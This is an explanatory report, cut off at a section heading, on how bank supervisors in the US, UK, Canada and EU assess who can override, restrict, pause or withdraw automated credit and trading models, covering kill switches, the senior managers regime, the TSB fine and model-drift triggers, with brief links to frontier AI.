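# How bank supervisors assess the power to stop automated decision systems, and what this means for frontier AI

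## What the power to intervene consists of, and how banks are supervised

Banks use automated systems to score loan applicants, price risk, screen payments for fraud and send orders to exchanges. Suppose a bank has used the same credit model for three years. The model learned from borrowers with steady wages, but more and more applicants now have irregular income from several jobs. It begins to reject people who would have repaid and accept others who will default. The model still returns scores as promptly as before, and the losses will take months to appear in the accounts. Someone at the bank has to notice the errors, decide they are bad enough to act on, and stop the model, perhaps while the head of lending insists that the quarter's targets depend on keeping it running.

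Intervention authority is the power of an identified person or function (a department or committee with a fixed role) to override, restrict, stop or withdraw an automated system. This report uses the term because bank rules describe the power in different words and seldom in one place. Supervisors, the public authorities that monitor individual financial firms and can require changes, have long examined parts of it. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued examination guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and kept it until April 2026, when it withdrew the guidance with its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Supervisors now ask about intervention more directly. Quartz (2026), drawing on a Reuters story, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve raise AI in every routine bank review. Their examiners ask whether a bank has kill switches, functions that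 halt a system at once, and which people or roles may step in when a system fails. At the time of the report, the agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not required any particular practice.

### Five forms of intervention

The bank in the example could intervene in its model in several ways, which differ in the people, tools and courage they require.

The smallest intervention is to override one decision. A loan officer reads the file of an applicant whom the model rejected, sees two years of regular rent payments and some savings, and approves the loan. The model is unchanged and will reject the next applicant like this one. Overrides take little effort, and a series of them in the same direction can be an early sign that the model has gone wrong.

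A bank can also restrict what the system does. For example, it might let the model decide only on salaried applicants and send everyone else to human underwriters, who judge loan applications. The US banking agencies similarly suggest in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank might limit a model's use if it urgently needs the model before it has finished checking it.

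Pausing a system means stopping it temporarily, with the intention of restarting it. For example, a trading desk might pause an algorithm that has begun to send odd orders, find the fault and restart it the next morning. But pausing usually has consequences of its own. A bank that pauses its fraud filter must either let payments through unscreened or hold them all, and a bank that pauses its credit model needs underwriters who still know how to do the work by hand.

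Withdrawing a system permanently tends to take longer because other systems depend on it. The bank may use the credit score to price loans and forecast losses, and it needs a replacement for the score in each use before it can retire the model.

Stopping a system does not repair what it has already done, so undoing is a separate form of intervention. A bank may reconsider applicants it wrongly refused or refund customers it overcharged. Supervisors call the review of old files a lookback, and the OCC has become more reluctant to demand one. In *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring explains that OCC examiners now need a senior official's approval and specified grounds, such as facts pointing to substantial consumer harm, to require a lookback. Some actions cannot be undone. For example, a kill switch on a trading algorithm cancels pending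 orders, but completed trades usually stand.

### Human in the loop and human on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, like a loan officer who signs off every approval. A human on the loop watches the system and can step in, like an analyst who follows a screen of automated payments. Speed often settles which of the two is practical. A trading algorithm can send many orders in the time a person takes to read one, so nobody can approve them singly. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, has a component on both arrangements. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for what it used to call artificial intelligence, after an executive order of the same year.)

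Either label can apply to a person who has little power to intervene. A loan officer is formally in the loop even with four minutes per file and a screen that already recommends approval. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) repeats a warning by the legal scholar Riikka Koulu that the human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell". The paper also distinguishes control, which means acting on a system before or while it runs, from oversight, which means reviewing it afterwards or setting policy for it. Under these definitions, an executive who reads a monthly report on the credit model has oversight of it but does not control it.

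The effectiveness of a human on the loop depends heavily on what triggers the alarm. The Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, asked for comments in mid-2026 on a draft set of sound practices for AI in finance. One respondent, Shankar S, pointed out that in one of the draft's examples, the human steps in when the AI's outputs have low confidence. The system's own confidence then determines when anyone checks it. Shankar would ask instead "whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees". The objection seems right for the credit model above, which was wrong without showing low confidence. An alarm tied to its confidence might never have sounded. A count of new borrowers who miss their first payments would have caught the problem, though rather late.

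### What a supervisor does

The power to stop the credit model belongs to the bank. The supervisor's job is to find out whether that power is real and to press for changes if it is not. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* says that examiners "do not run or manage banks" and compares them to referees, who watch the play, warn and penalise. Regulation sets the rules, while supervision deals with how well a bank manages its risks, including those that no rule-writer foresaw.

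Supervisors' main tool is the examination, a review of the firm through documents, interviews, tests and on-site work. The Federal Reserve divides it into six steps. Examiners first decide what to look at, based mostly on where they see risk. They then tell the bank in writing which documents they want and whom they will interview. Next they read the documents, test processes and meet staff and management. They form an assessment and send the bank a written report, and management replies with plans to fix any weaknesses. Once the bank has made the fixes, the examiners check that they work. For the credit model, they might ask for the record of the last time anyone restricted it, and then ask the person named in the bank's policy what she would do if it drifted again.

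When examiners find a weakness that the bank must correct, they issue a confidential written finding called a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA). A bank that does not address an MRA risks a lower supervisory rating, which is also confidential, and then a formal enforcement action.

The OCC generally conducts full-scope reviews every 12 to 18 months, according to its *Examinations Overview*. In September 2026, the federal agencies allowed more small banks onto the 18-month cycle (*Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). A model can misjudge many applicants in that time, so the bank's own staff have to act between reviews, which gives examiners a reason to ask who those staff are.

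### Rules and guidance

Rules are legally binding, and a bank that breaks one may face orders and fines. Supervisory guidance states what supervisors regard as sound practice. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, wrote into its regulations the principle that guidance is not binding by itself (FDIC, 2021).

In their guidance on models, the US agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to an "unsafe or unsound practice".

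Much of US bank supervision depends legally on that phrase. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a binding OCC and FDIC rule in force since 2 November, defines it. To take formal enforcement action on this ground, the agencies must show that the bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. They must also show that the departure has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or is likely to harm it or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. For an MRA, examiners need only show that such harm "could reasonably be expected", or that the bank has broken a banking law. They raise any lesser weakness as a supervisory observation, which the bank may choose not to act on.

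If examiners discover that nobody at a bank has ever tried switching off its credit model, they have grounds to require a fix when the model decides most of the bank's lending or its errors breach a lending law. If the model handles only a small sideline, they can probably do no more than comment on the lack of testing.

The Federal Reserve did not join that rule but set a comparable threshold in instructions to its own staff. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) allows an MRA on safety grounds only where a deficiency has done significant financial harm or creates "a significant probability of significant harm". This April memo replaced one from October 2025, and the Federal Reserve published a further version in September 2026. Rules change more slowly, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before undoing one.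 Instructions to examiners also apply to banks only indirectly. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's framework on super intelligence sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

### Who supervises what

In the United States, who supervises a bank depends on its charter, which is its licence to operate. The OCC supervises national banks. According to the San Francisco Fed, a bank with a state charter answers to its state's agency and to either the Federal Reserve, if it has joined the Federal Reserve System, or the FDIC, if it has not. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks. Federal supervision extends to companies that do certain work for banks under contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*. This matters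 when a supplier runs the model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the brokers and dealers of banking groups that trade securities.

In the United Kingdom, two regulators supervise banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises their soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. Together they run the senior managers regime, which holds approved individuals personally accountable for specified parts of the business.

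The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the most significant banks in the euro area, and national authorities supervise the rest. National authorities also supervise trading firms and markets across the European Union. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts detailed standards for this area and tries to keep the national authorities' practice consistent. One large bank may therefore answer to one authority for its credit model and to another for its trading algorithms, and the two authorities may expect quite different things of the person who can stop these systems.

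### The six questions

The six questions below organize requirements that different authorities wrote at different times and in different terms, so that readers can compare a rule on trading algorithms with guidance on credit models. None of these authorities has adopted the questions as a test.

1. Who holds the power? A policy that gives it to "management" leaves open who answers the phone on a Sunday.
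2. What triggers it? The bank may have fixed a threshold in advance, such as a default rate, or it may rely on somebody's judgement.
3. By what technical means does it work? A person may have every right to stop the credit model and no access to the software that runs it.
4. Can the holder act against the business? The US agencies touch on this under the name "effective challenge", critical review by people with the expertise, the independence and the standing in the organisation to get a model changed.
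5. What proves that it works? A log of past interventions or a rehearsed shutdown is better evidence than a written procedure.
6. What follows if nobody uses it? The consequence may fall on the bank, on a named individual, or on no one.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a well-tested switch is of little use if the person who controls it depends on the head of lending for their bonus.

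The questions can also be asked of companies that are not banks. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Banks and other organisations that use these models are called deployers, and most of them did not build the models they use.

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that has no single fixed use and acts through software tools to pursue open-ended tasks. The credit model only returns a score, whereas an agent might read an applicant's file, write to her employer and send her the money. The OCC advises its examiners to consider such consequences before technical sophistication, because a simple agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

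## Naming the person who can intervene

A fine on a bank falls mostly on its shareholders, and the managers whose decisions led to it may have left by the time it arrives. Financial regulators therefore also make individuals responsible for some duties. They hope a manager who could lose her own money and career will ask harder questions before something goes wrong.

Naming a person can establish accountability, authority or access, and bank documents often merge the three. An accountable person must answer for the system afterwards to the board or a regulator. An authorised person has the right, given by the bank, to stop the system. A person with access has the login or button needed to stop it, or can immediately reach someone who does.

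Suppose the bank with the failing credit model makes its chief operating officer accountable for the model. The head of model risk has the authority to suspend it, but only an engineer in another city has an account that can switch it off. This arrangement works as long as the three can reach each other. If the engineer is on a long flight, the other two can't stop the model from rejecting good applicants. An engineer who is at his desk but has no authority to suspend the model may not help much either. He will probably wait for permission, because if he acts without it he will have to explain the lost business.

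### The UK regime step by step

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, is one of the most detailed attempts to assign duties to individual bankers. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. The regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to most other financial firms.

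The regulators keep a numbered list of senior management functions. For example, the chief risk officer holds SMF4 and the head of operations and technology holds SMF24. Before someone takes up one of these roles, the bank must check that the person is honest, competent and financially sound, and the PRA or the FCA must approve the appointment. The FCA reported in April 2026 that the PRA had decided 98% of its latest applications within two months.

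The bank also submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what this manager answers for. A separate map shows how all the managers' responsibilities fit together, so that regulators can look for gaps. Some responsibilities are "prescribed", meaning the bank must give them to a named senior manager.

If the bank breaks a rule in the manager's area, the regulators can act against her personally, but they must prove that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove their own diligence, but dropped the idea in 2016. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. Neither duty makes a manager liable for every failure in her area.

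Certification covers a larger group of less senior staff whose mistakes could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The bank, not the regulators, must certify at least once a year that they are fit for their jobs. One of the FCA's certification functions, algorithmic trading, covers people who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm or a material change to one, and people who monitor whether an algorithm still complies with the firm's obligations.

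Certified staff work much closer to the system than a chief risk officer does, but certification concerns their fitness for the role. It does not by itself give them the authority to halt a profitable algorithm or the login needed to do it. A statement of responsibilities has the same limitation. A bank can use it to record who may switch a system off, but the statement can be complete without mentioning that power.

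Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models should also give responsibility for the overall model risk framework to the most appropriate senior manager or managers. The framework covers models bought from suppliers and models that use machine learning, and the PRA's other principles deal with how banks classify, validate and limit them. The senior manager is responsible for the procedures for withdrawing a model, but somebody else decides whether to withdraw a particular one, such as the credit model, so the bank needs to name that person too.

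### The US certificate and the EU contact rule

The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers such access. They must maintain risk controls over the orders they send and review these controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify annually that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the firm carried out the review.

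This puts accountability at the top of the firm and brings the subject to the chief executive's attention once a year. It does not settle who stops an algorithm on a given day, and the chief executive of a large broker is probably among the people least able to do it. The certificate can also become a formality. The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of runaway trading in August 2012. The SEC later found, among more serious failings, that the chief executive's certificate for that year had not certified that the firm's controls complied with the rule.

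Article 2 of RTS 6, the European Union's detailed standard for firms that trade by algorithm, sets requirements for compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules. At all times, they must have either direct access to the kill function or direct contact with the people who have that access. They must also be in contact with whoever is responsible for each algorithm, and have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

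Article 2 mainly ensures that compliance staff can reach the person able to shut off the algorithm. A compliance officer who sees orders that look like market manipulation can call that person directly, without going through the head of the trading desk, whose profits are at stake. Article 2 leaves the firm to decide whether that person must do as she asks, and it attaches no personal penalty to ignoring her. The American rule identifies someone the regulator can pursue, while the European rule gives compliance staff someone to call during the incident. A firm could comply with both rules without giving anyone clear authority to stop the algorithm.

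### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, over a failed move to a new computer platform. The case did not involve AI, but its central question was whether a named person had good enough grounds for letting a system go live. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) gives unusually detailed reasoning about what Abarca should have done.

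TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, to build and run the new platform. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. His statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration, and he also answered for the bank's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would destabilise the bank.

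Abarca had influence over whether the switchover went ahead. TSB planned it for November 2017, and when the work ran late, he played a major part in postponing it.

On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. It added that three of its four critical subcontractors had confirmed their own readiness. Abarca relied on this letter on 17 April, when he attested in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation could "be relied upon". The board's papers did not include the letter.

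TSB switched over the following weekend. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it. After the switch it was practically impossible to return to the Lloyds platform, so TSB's last real opportunity to stop was when it decided to proceed.

The PRA judged Abarca on what he knew before the breakdown and what he did about it, and did not treat the breakdown itself as proof that he had failed in his duty. Some services had already moved to the new platform and suffered incidents, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to deliver the rest. He knew that tests were outstanding when SABIS wrote its letter, but he did not ask for an updated one before assuring the board. He also did not check whether SABIS had looked critically at its subcontractors'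 confirmations, which the PRA considered partly statements of "good intention or expectations". The PRA concluded that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. Under that standard, a manager who investigates properly but makes the wrong decision could still have met their duty.

The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. He settled early and paid £81,620. The PRA made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness. TSB had already paid the PRA £18.9 million.

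The reasoning applies fairly directly to kill switches. A senior manager who tells the board that the bank can shut off a supplier's AI system, with only the supplier's letter as evidence, is in much the same position as Abarca. But the case is a limited precedent because he settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's argument. In *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, the law firm Macfarlanes also points out that the findings concerned assurance that Abarca personally gave. It remained to be seen whether a senior manager would be liable for her subordinates' conduct. This matters a lot for automated systems, since the person who overlooks an alarm may well be several levels below the person named in the statement.

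### Who answers for AI

UK rules do not prescribe a senior manager responsibility for AI, so each bank decides where to put it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services*, the FCA considers that AI governance in banks falls within the chief operations function and the chief risk function, and has ruled out a dedicated function for now. The head of operations usually runs the AI system and has to deal with the disruption if it stops, while the chief risk officer challenges it and may have no staff who could switch it off. If a bank names both without dividing the work, each may expect the other to act. Addleshaw Goddard advises firms to assign the responsibility now and record it in the relevant manager's statement of responsibilities.

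In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), which concluded that the regulators were not doing enough. The committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year, including on how the senior managers regime applies to AI. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported similar concerns among lawyers and calls for the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

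In its reply, published in April, the FCA pointed to a 2024 document explaining how existing rules apply to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA also promised examples of good and poor practice, but no new rules.

Firms seem to have wanted the accountability model clarified more than changed. In July, the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance by one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), no firm that took part in the review argued for a different accountability model, although many were working out how to keep complying as their use of AI changed. The law firm CMS's note *The Mills Review* describes the meaning of "reasonable steps" as an open question.

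The difficulty comes from what the review calls a spectrum of autonomy. At one end, people perform or direct individual tasks. Further along, they set boundaries, grant permissions and observe the results. A manager who directs individual tasks can show that she read the file, but a manager at the other end never sees most of the decisions. Her reasonable steps have to be things such as the limits she set, the warnings she arranged to receive and what she did when one arrived. Mills recommended that the FCA explain how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps when they don't see most decisions.

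The FCA published its examples in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. Governance and accountability was one of three areas it covered, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. In late November, the FCA turned to agentic AI and reminded firms that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. This reminder makes it clear that a manager cannot blame the agent, but it doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

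A dedicated senior manager for AI would give supervisors a single contact and might bring more expertise. But banks use AI in lending, fraud detection, trading and customer service, so this manager would have to answer for decisions in businesses they do not run. The head of lending could also start to regard the credit model as someone else's responsibility. The FCA's choice to leave responsibility with the existing managers looks right for systems with one fixed use. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant that every department uses, because no existing manager is the obvious one to hold responsible.

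### A lighter regime

While the FCA was explaining how the regime applies to AI, the government and both regulators were cutting it back. According to *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, by the law firm HFW, they want to halve its overall burden while keeping individual accountability. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. They cover matters such as criminal record checks, statements of responsibilities and the "12-week rule", which lets somebody stand in for an absent senior manager without prior approval. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) has the full list.

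These rules are mostly administrative, but the one on stand-ins bears on intervention. A stand-in may be the person called on to intervene, so a bank that hands over the title for two months should also hand over the authority and the access.

The next phase depends on legislation and could matter more. The Treasury intends to develop what the FCA calls a "more proportionate replacement" for the Certification Regime, which covers people who approve and monitor trading algorithms. Dropping the annual paperwork would probably do little harm. But if banks also no longer had to identify these people, the UK would still have accountable executives but no formal record of the staff who work closest to the controls.

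### Does naming individuals work?

The main argument for naming people is that it makes a specific person responsible for a problem. When a supervisor asks who decided to keep the credit model running, a committee can reply that it noted the concern and asked for a further paper, but a named manager has to give reasons for the decision. She also has an incentive to find out about problems early, since ignorance is a poor defence if she could reasonably have known.

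The other argument for naming a person is deterrence. A large bank may be willing to pay an occasional fine if the system that causes it is profitable enough. The Mills Review, as quoted by A&O Shearman, suggests that personal accountability could restrain firms in a technological race from treating sanctions as "a priced risk rather than a constraint". This is plausible, because a manager who loses her career bears that loss herself. But it depends on managers believing that they will face enforcement. Macfarlanes cite FCA figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, but an investigation can end without action. A fine of about a tenth of one year's income, like Abarca's, may worry an executive less than the publicity.

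The evidence on the regime's effects is favourable but weak. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, around 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. During the recent reform, firms found the regime broadly effective but too burdensome to administer, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability*. These are opinions, and firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator that its regime has had no effect. The rules took effect at all the banks at once, so it is hard to compare similar banks with and without them. It is unclear whether named managers stop bad systems any sooner.

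Critics worry that naming one person makes her a scapegoat for a collective failure. At TSB, several executives, two executive committees and the board took part in the migration, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on it. The PRA fined the bank and one man. The finding against him seems fair, because it concerned a specific assurance he gave about a supplier he was responsible for. It would be much harder to judge a case where the named manager had warned her colleagues and been overruled. Statements of responsibilities do not record who overruled whom, so a manager in that position has good reason to put her objection in writing.

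The PRA notice offers good evidence for the complaint about defensive paperwork. The memo recommending that TSB go ahead ran to 972 pages. It included signed attestations from the heads of the business functions, which were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph on SABIS. The letter with the caveats was in a virtual data room the whole time. People who sign such attestations hope to protect themselves, but a board learns very little from them when they are nearly all the same.

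Personal liability might also make managers too cautious, or cautious about the wrong things. A manager may have to answer for harm to customers if she leaves a faulty fraud filter running, but also for the disruption if she stops it and payments freeze for a day. The rules require only reasonable steps, which should protect a sensible decision either way. But a manager who is unsure may prefer to commission a review, which looks diligent and postpones the choice. Banks can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on when she should stop the system and making clear that they will not punish her for a false alarm.

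The most serious objection is that a manager may be held responsible for something they cannot control. TSB depended on 85 subcontractors with which it had no contracts of its own. The PRA answered that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities" and that Abarca should have pressed SABIS harder. This is reasonable where pressing harder would have produced better information, but less so for a large AI model whose supplier cannot fully explain its behaviour either. Even then, a manager can find out who at the bank is authorised to disconnect the model, whether that person has the necessary access at night and when somebody last tried disconnecting it.

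## Restricting or withdrawing a model

Different people can reject or restrict the credit model at different stages of its life. Before launch, a committee may decline to approve it. Two years later, the head of model risk may limit it to salaried applicants after an analyst reports that the borrower population has changed. Supervisors treat these decisions as part of model risk management, the controls a bank applies to building, checking, using and withdrawing quantitative models.

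For fifteen years, US banks worked under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2. The British counterpart is SS1/23, a set of PRA principles that also calls for a senior manager to be accountable for model risk. Of the three countries, Canada has the newest approach to models that learn by themselves. *Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by its supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), explicitly covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027.

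### From inventory to approval

A bank needs an inventory of its models before it can control them. Under the 2011 guidance, the inventory should list any restrictions on each model's use, the people responsible for building and checking the model, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. If a model's owner never lists it, it may not reach anyone who could refuse it, so OSFI expects institutions to survey their own departments for unlisted models. The PRA wants the inventory to compare each model's intended use with its actual use. For the credit model, this comparison could reveal that a score built for salaried workers is now used to assess freelancers.

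The bank then sorts its models into risk tiers. In the UK, the tier depends on how much money or how many customers a model affects, and on how complex it is. In Canada, the rating also determines how senior the person who approves the model must be. A low rating means fewer checks and an easier approval, so the head of lending has a reason to argue for one. The PRA expects validators to reassess the tier independently. OSFI lets the reviewer dispute the rating and asks the approver to confirm it.

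Validation is a critical check by people who did not build the model and have no stake in the result. They examine the theory, data and code, run the model on extreme inputs, compare it with alternatives and test its forecasts on borrowers whose data was not used to build it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC said that if validators found significant deficiencies, the bank should not allow the model's use, or should permit it only "under very tight constraints", until it had resolved them. If the flaws were too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

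In both the UK and Canada, validators make a recommendation, and a separate approver, who may be an individual or a committee, makes that decision. Validators therefore need enough standing that people who want the model to go live take them seriously. The US agencies call the result "effective challenge", and in 2011 they said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators lack the incentive to object if their bonuses depend on lending volume, and they lack influence if the approver can safely ignore them.

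Influence is the hardest of these to verify, because it depends partly on personalities. The agencies suggested looking for "a pattern of actual instances" in which the bank had changed a model, or its use, because of validation, which an examiner can check quite easily. If validators have reviewed 200 models and none was changed as a result, either the models were unusually good or the bank does not listen to its validators.

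Approvers often attach conditions. They might approve the credit model for salaried applicants only, cap the loans it may grant and require a better data feed by June. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if the bank has compensating controls, or if the people involved justify using the model anyway. The second option is rather loose, since those people include the ones who want the model. Under the 2011 US guidance, control staff could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation, but these exceptions should be subject to other controls, such as deadlines and limits on use. Somebody also has to check in June whether the data feed exists, because otherwise the bank could keep using the model without meeting the condition.

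### Overrides as a warning sign

Once a model is in use, its owner is responsible for its performance. In the UK, owners, users and validators share the work of monitoring it. Staff who disagree with the model's outputs provide some of the most useful evidence.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out. They said that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, were often a sign that the model needed to be revised or redeveloped.

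Suppose the credit model rejects 400 applicants with irregular income, and underwriters approve 60 of them anyway. A year later, 2 of the 60 have defaulted, about the same rate as among borrowers the model approved. This suggests the model is too harsh on at least some of this group. The other 340 might have defaulted more often, because the underwriters presumably picked the most promising files. A validator could learn more by having the bank approve a small random sample of the rejected applicants, although the bank would have to accept some losses.

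A low override rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may be good or the loan officers may have too little time to disagree with it. Monitoring overrides works only if loan officers feel free to make them, so banks have a reason not to punish them for every override that ends badly.

The PRA also lists analysing overrides as part of monitoring, but by overrides it mainly means adjustments to a model's results, such as adding 10% to every loss forecast. If a bank keeps making the same adjustment for the same weakness, the PRA expects it to consider whether the model's design is at fault. OSFI names "excessive overrides" as a possible reason to retire a model.

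### A worked trigger

A bank can also fix a numerical trigger in advance. A common one for credit models is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the current mix of applicants has moved from the mix the bank expected when it built the model. An analyst sorts applicants into bands, usually by score, and adds up one term per band:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

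Suppose the bank expected 50% of applicants to score high, 30% in the middle and 20% low. This quarter the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |

The terms sum to about 0.14. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a growing band cannot cancel out a shrinking one. Both the low and high bands moved by 15 percentage points, but the low band contributes more because it started smaller and its relative change was larger.

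By industry convention, analysts treat an index below 0.10 as stable, investigate one between 0.10 and 0.25, and treat one above 0.25 as a major shift that calls for action, often a rebuild. None of the American, British or Canadian texts sets these thresholds, and they do not vary with the number of applicants. If the bank built the model on a very large sample and nothing has changed since, chance alone still produces an average index of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of current applicants. With ten bands, that average is about 0.10 for 90 applicants and 0.001 for 9,000.

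The index also measures changes in the applicants, not errors in the model. If the newcomers really are riskier, a good model would give them low scores, and the index would still be 0.14. More dangerously, the index may stay near zero while the model gets steadily worse, for example if rents rise sharply and people with the same scores as before begin to default more often. A bank therefore needs to track repayments as well, even though they arrive later.

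An index of 0.14 gives a validator a reason to find out which applicants have moved into the low band. Suppose she finds that most of them have several jobs, and that those whom underwriters approved are repaying on time. She could then require underwriters to decide all applications from people with several jobs, the bank to reconsider its recent rejections in this group, and the developers to rebuild the model within 90 days. She could also require the bank to stop using the model to decide any new applications if the index passes 0.25 before then.

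She can order these measures only if the bank's policy lets her. If she can merely recommend them, the head of lending may spend the 90 days disputing what 0.14 means. There would be less to dispute if the bank agreed on the response when it set the threshold, before anyone knew whose targets the response would hurt.

### Models that change in small steps

The index also depends on the baseline the bank uses. Suppose the mix in the example had shifted over three quarters, with five percentage points moving from the high band to the low band each quarter. An analyst who compared each quarter with the previous one would get an index of about 0.015 each time and see nothing unusual, while comparing the final mix with the original would give 0.14.

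The same thing can happen with a model that updates itself. A bank might recalibrate its credit model every week on the latest repayments, with no single update large enough to need approval. After a year, the model could behave quite differently from the one the validator approved, though no one decided that it should.

Some banks told the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that constantly retesting models that recalibrate themselves, for example in algorithmic trading, would take too much computing power. In *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA maintained that banks must manage the risk of small recalibrations adding up to a material, untested change. *SS1/23* asks banks to test material changes that build up over time by comparing the model's outputs before and after the change with actual outcomes. In a letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, the Canadian supervisor, OSFI, lets banks set their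 own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed.

Letting banks choose the criteria makes sense, because a large change for a mortgage model might be trivial for a trading model. But a bank should probably measure changes against the last version a validator approved. Otherwise, small changes may add up to a large one without ever requiring new approval.

### After a breach

The PRA calls it an "exception" when a bank uses a model that it has not approved or validated, uses a model outside its purpose, or keeps using one that persistently breaches its performance limits. Exceptions for use should be temporary and have senior management's support. For important models, banks should set a maximum tolerance for poor performance and controls that apply once the model exceeds it. These controls may include closer monitoring or an alternative model.

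If a model has significant deficiencies, or has seriously breached its limits or is likely to, the bank "should consider" restricting it, for example by permitting it only under strict controls or prohibiting it for particular purposes. This wording gives the bank more discretion than the PRA's draft did. After banks objected that the draft was too prescriptive and that restrictions may not always be appropriate, the PRA removed three clauses on escalation. The objection was reasonable, because restricting a flawed fraud model could let more fraud through than leaving it on. But the change also means that a bank can breach its own limits, consider a restriction, decide against it and still comply with the principles.

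The PRA does not clearly say who should have the power to restrict a model. In its introductory chapters, it observes that control functions are more or less effective depending on their stature and authority, "for example to restrict the use of models", but it does not directly instruct banks to give them that authority. Under the principles themselves, though, validators should have access to the board, and banks should have a process for restricting or prohibiting a model. Banks must also assess themselves against the principles every year and show the PRA the results if it asks. The April 2026 amendment to SS1/23, set out in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), changed only a paragraph about banks that are new to the regime.

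OSFI is clearer about who can reject a model after launch. The bank's model approver decides whether a model is fit to enter use and whether it should "continue to be used". Reasons for withdrawing a model include a severe failure and repeated breaches. The bank should warn everyone who relies on the model, keep the old version for a time as a benchmark or fallback, and watch for effects on other systems. It should also have a contingency plan for when a model fails or becomes unavailable. Without one, an approver may hesitate to withdraw a model even when convinced that it is bad.

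### What the US agencies took out

The 2026 American guidance is shorter and more general than the text it replaced. The differences that bear on intervention are as follows.

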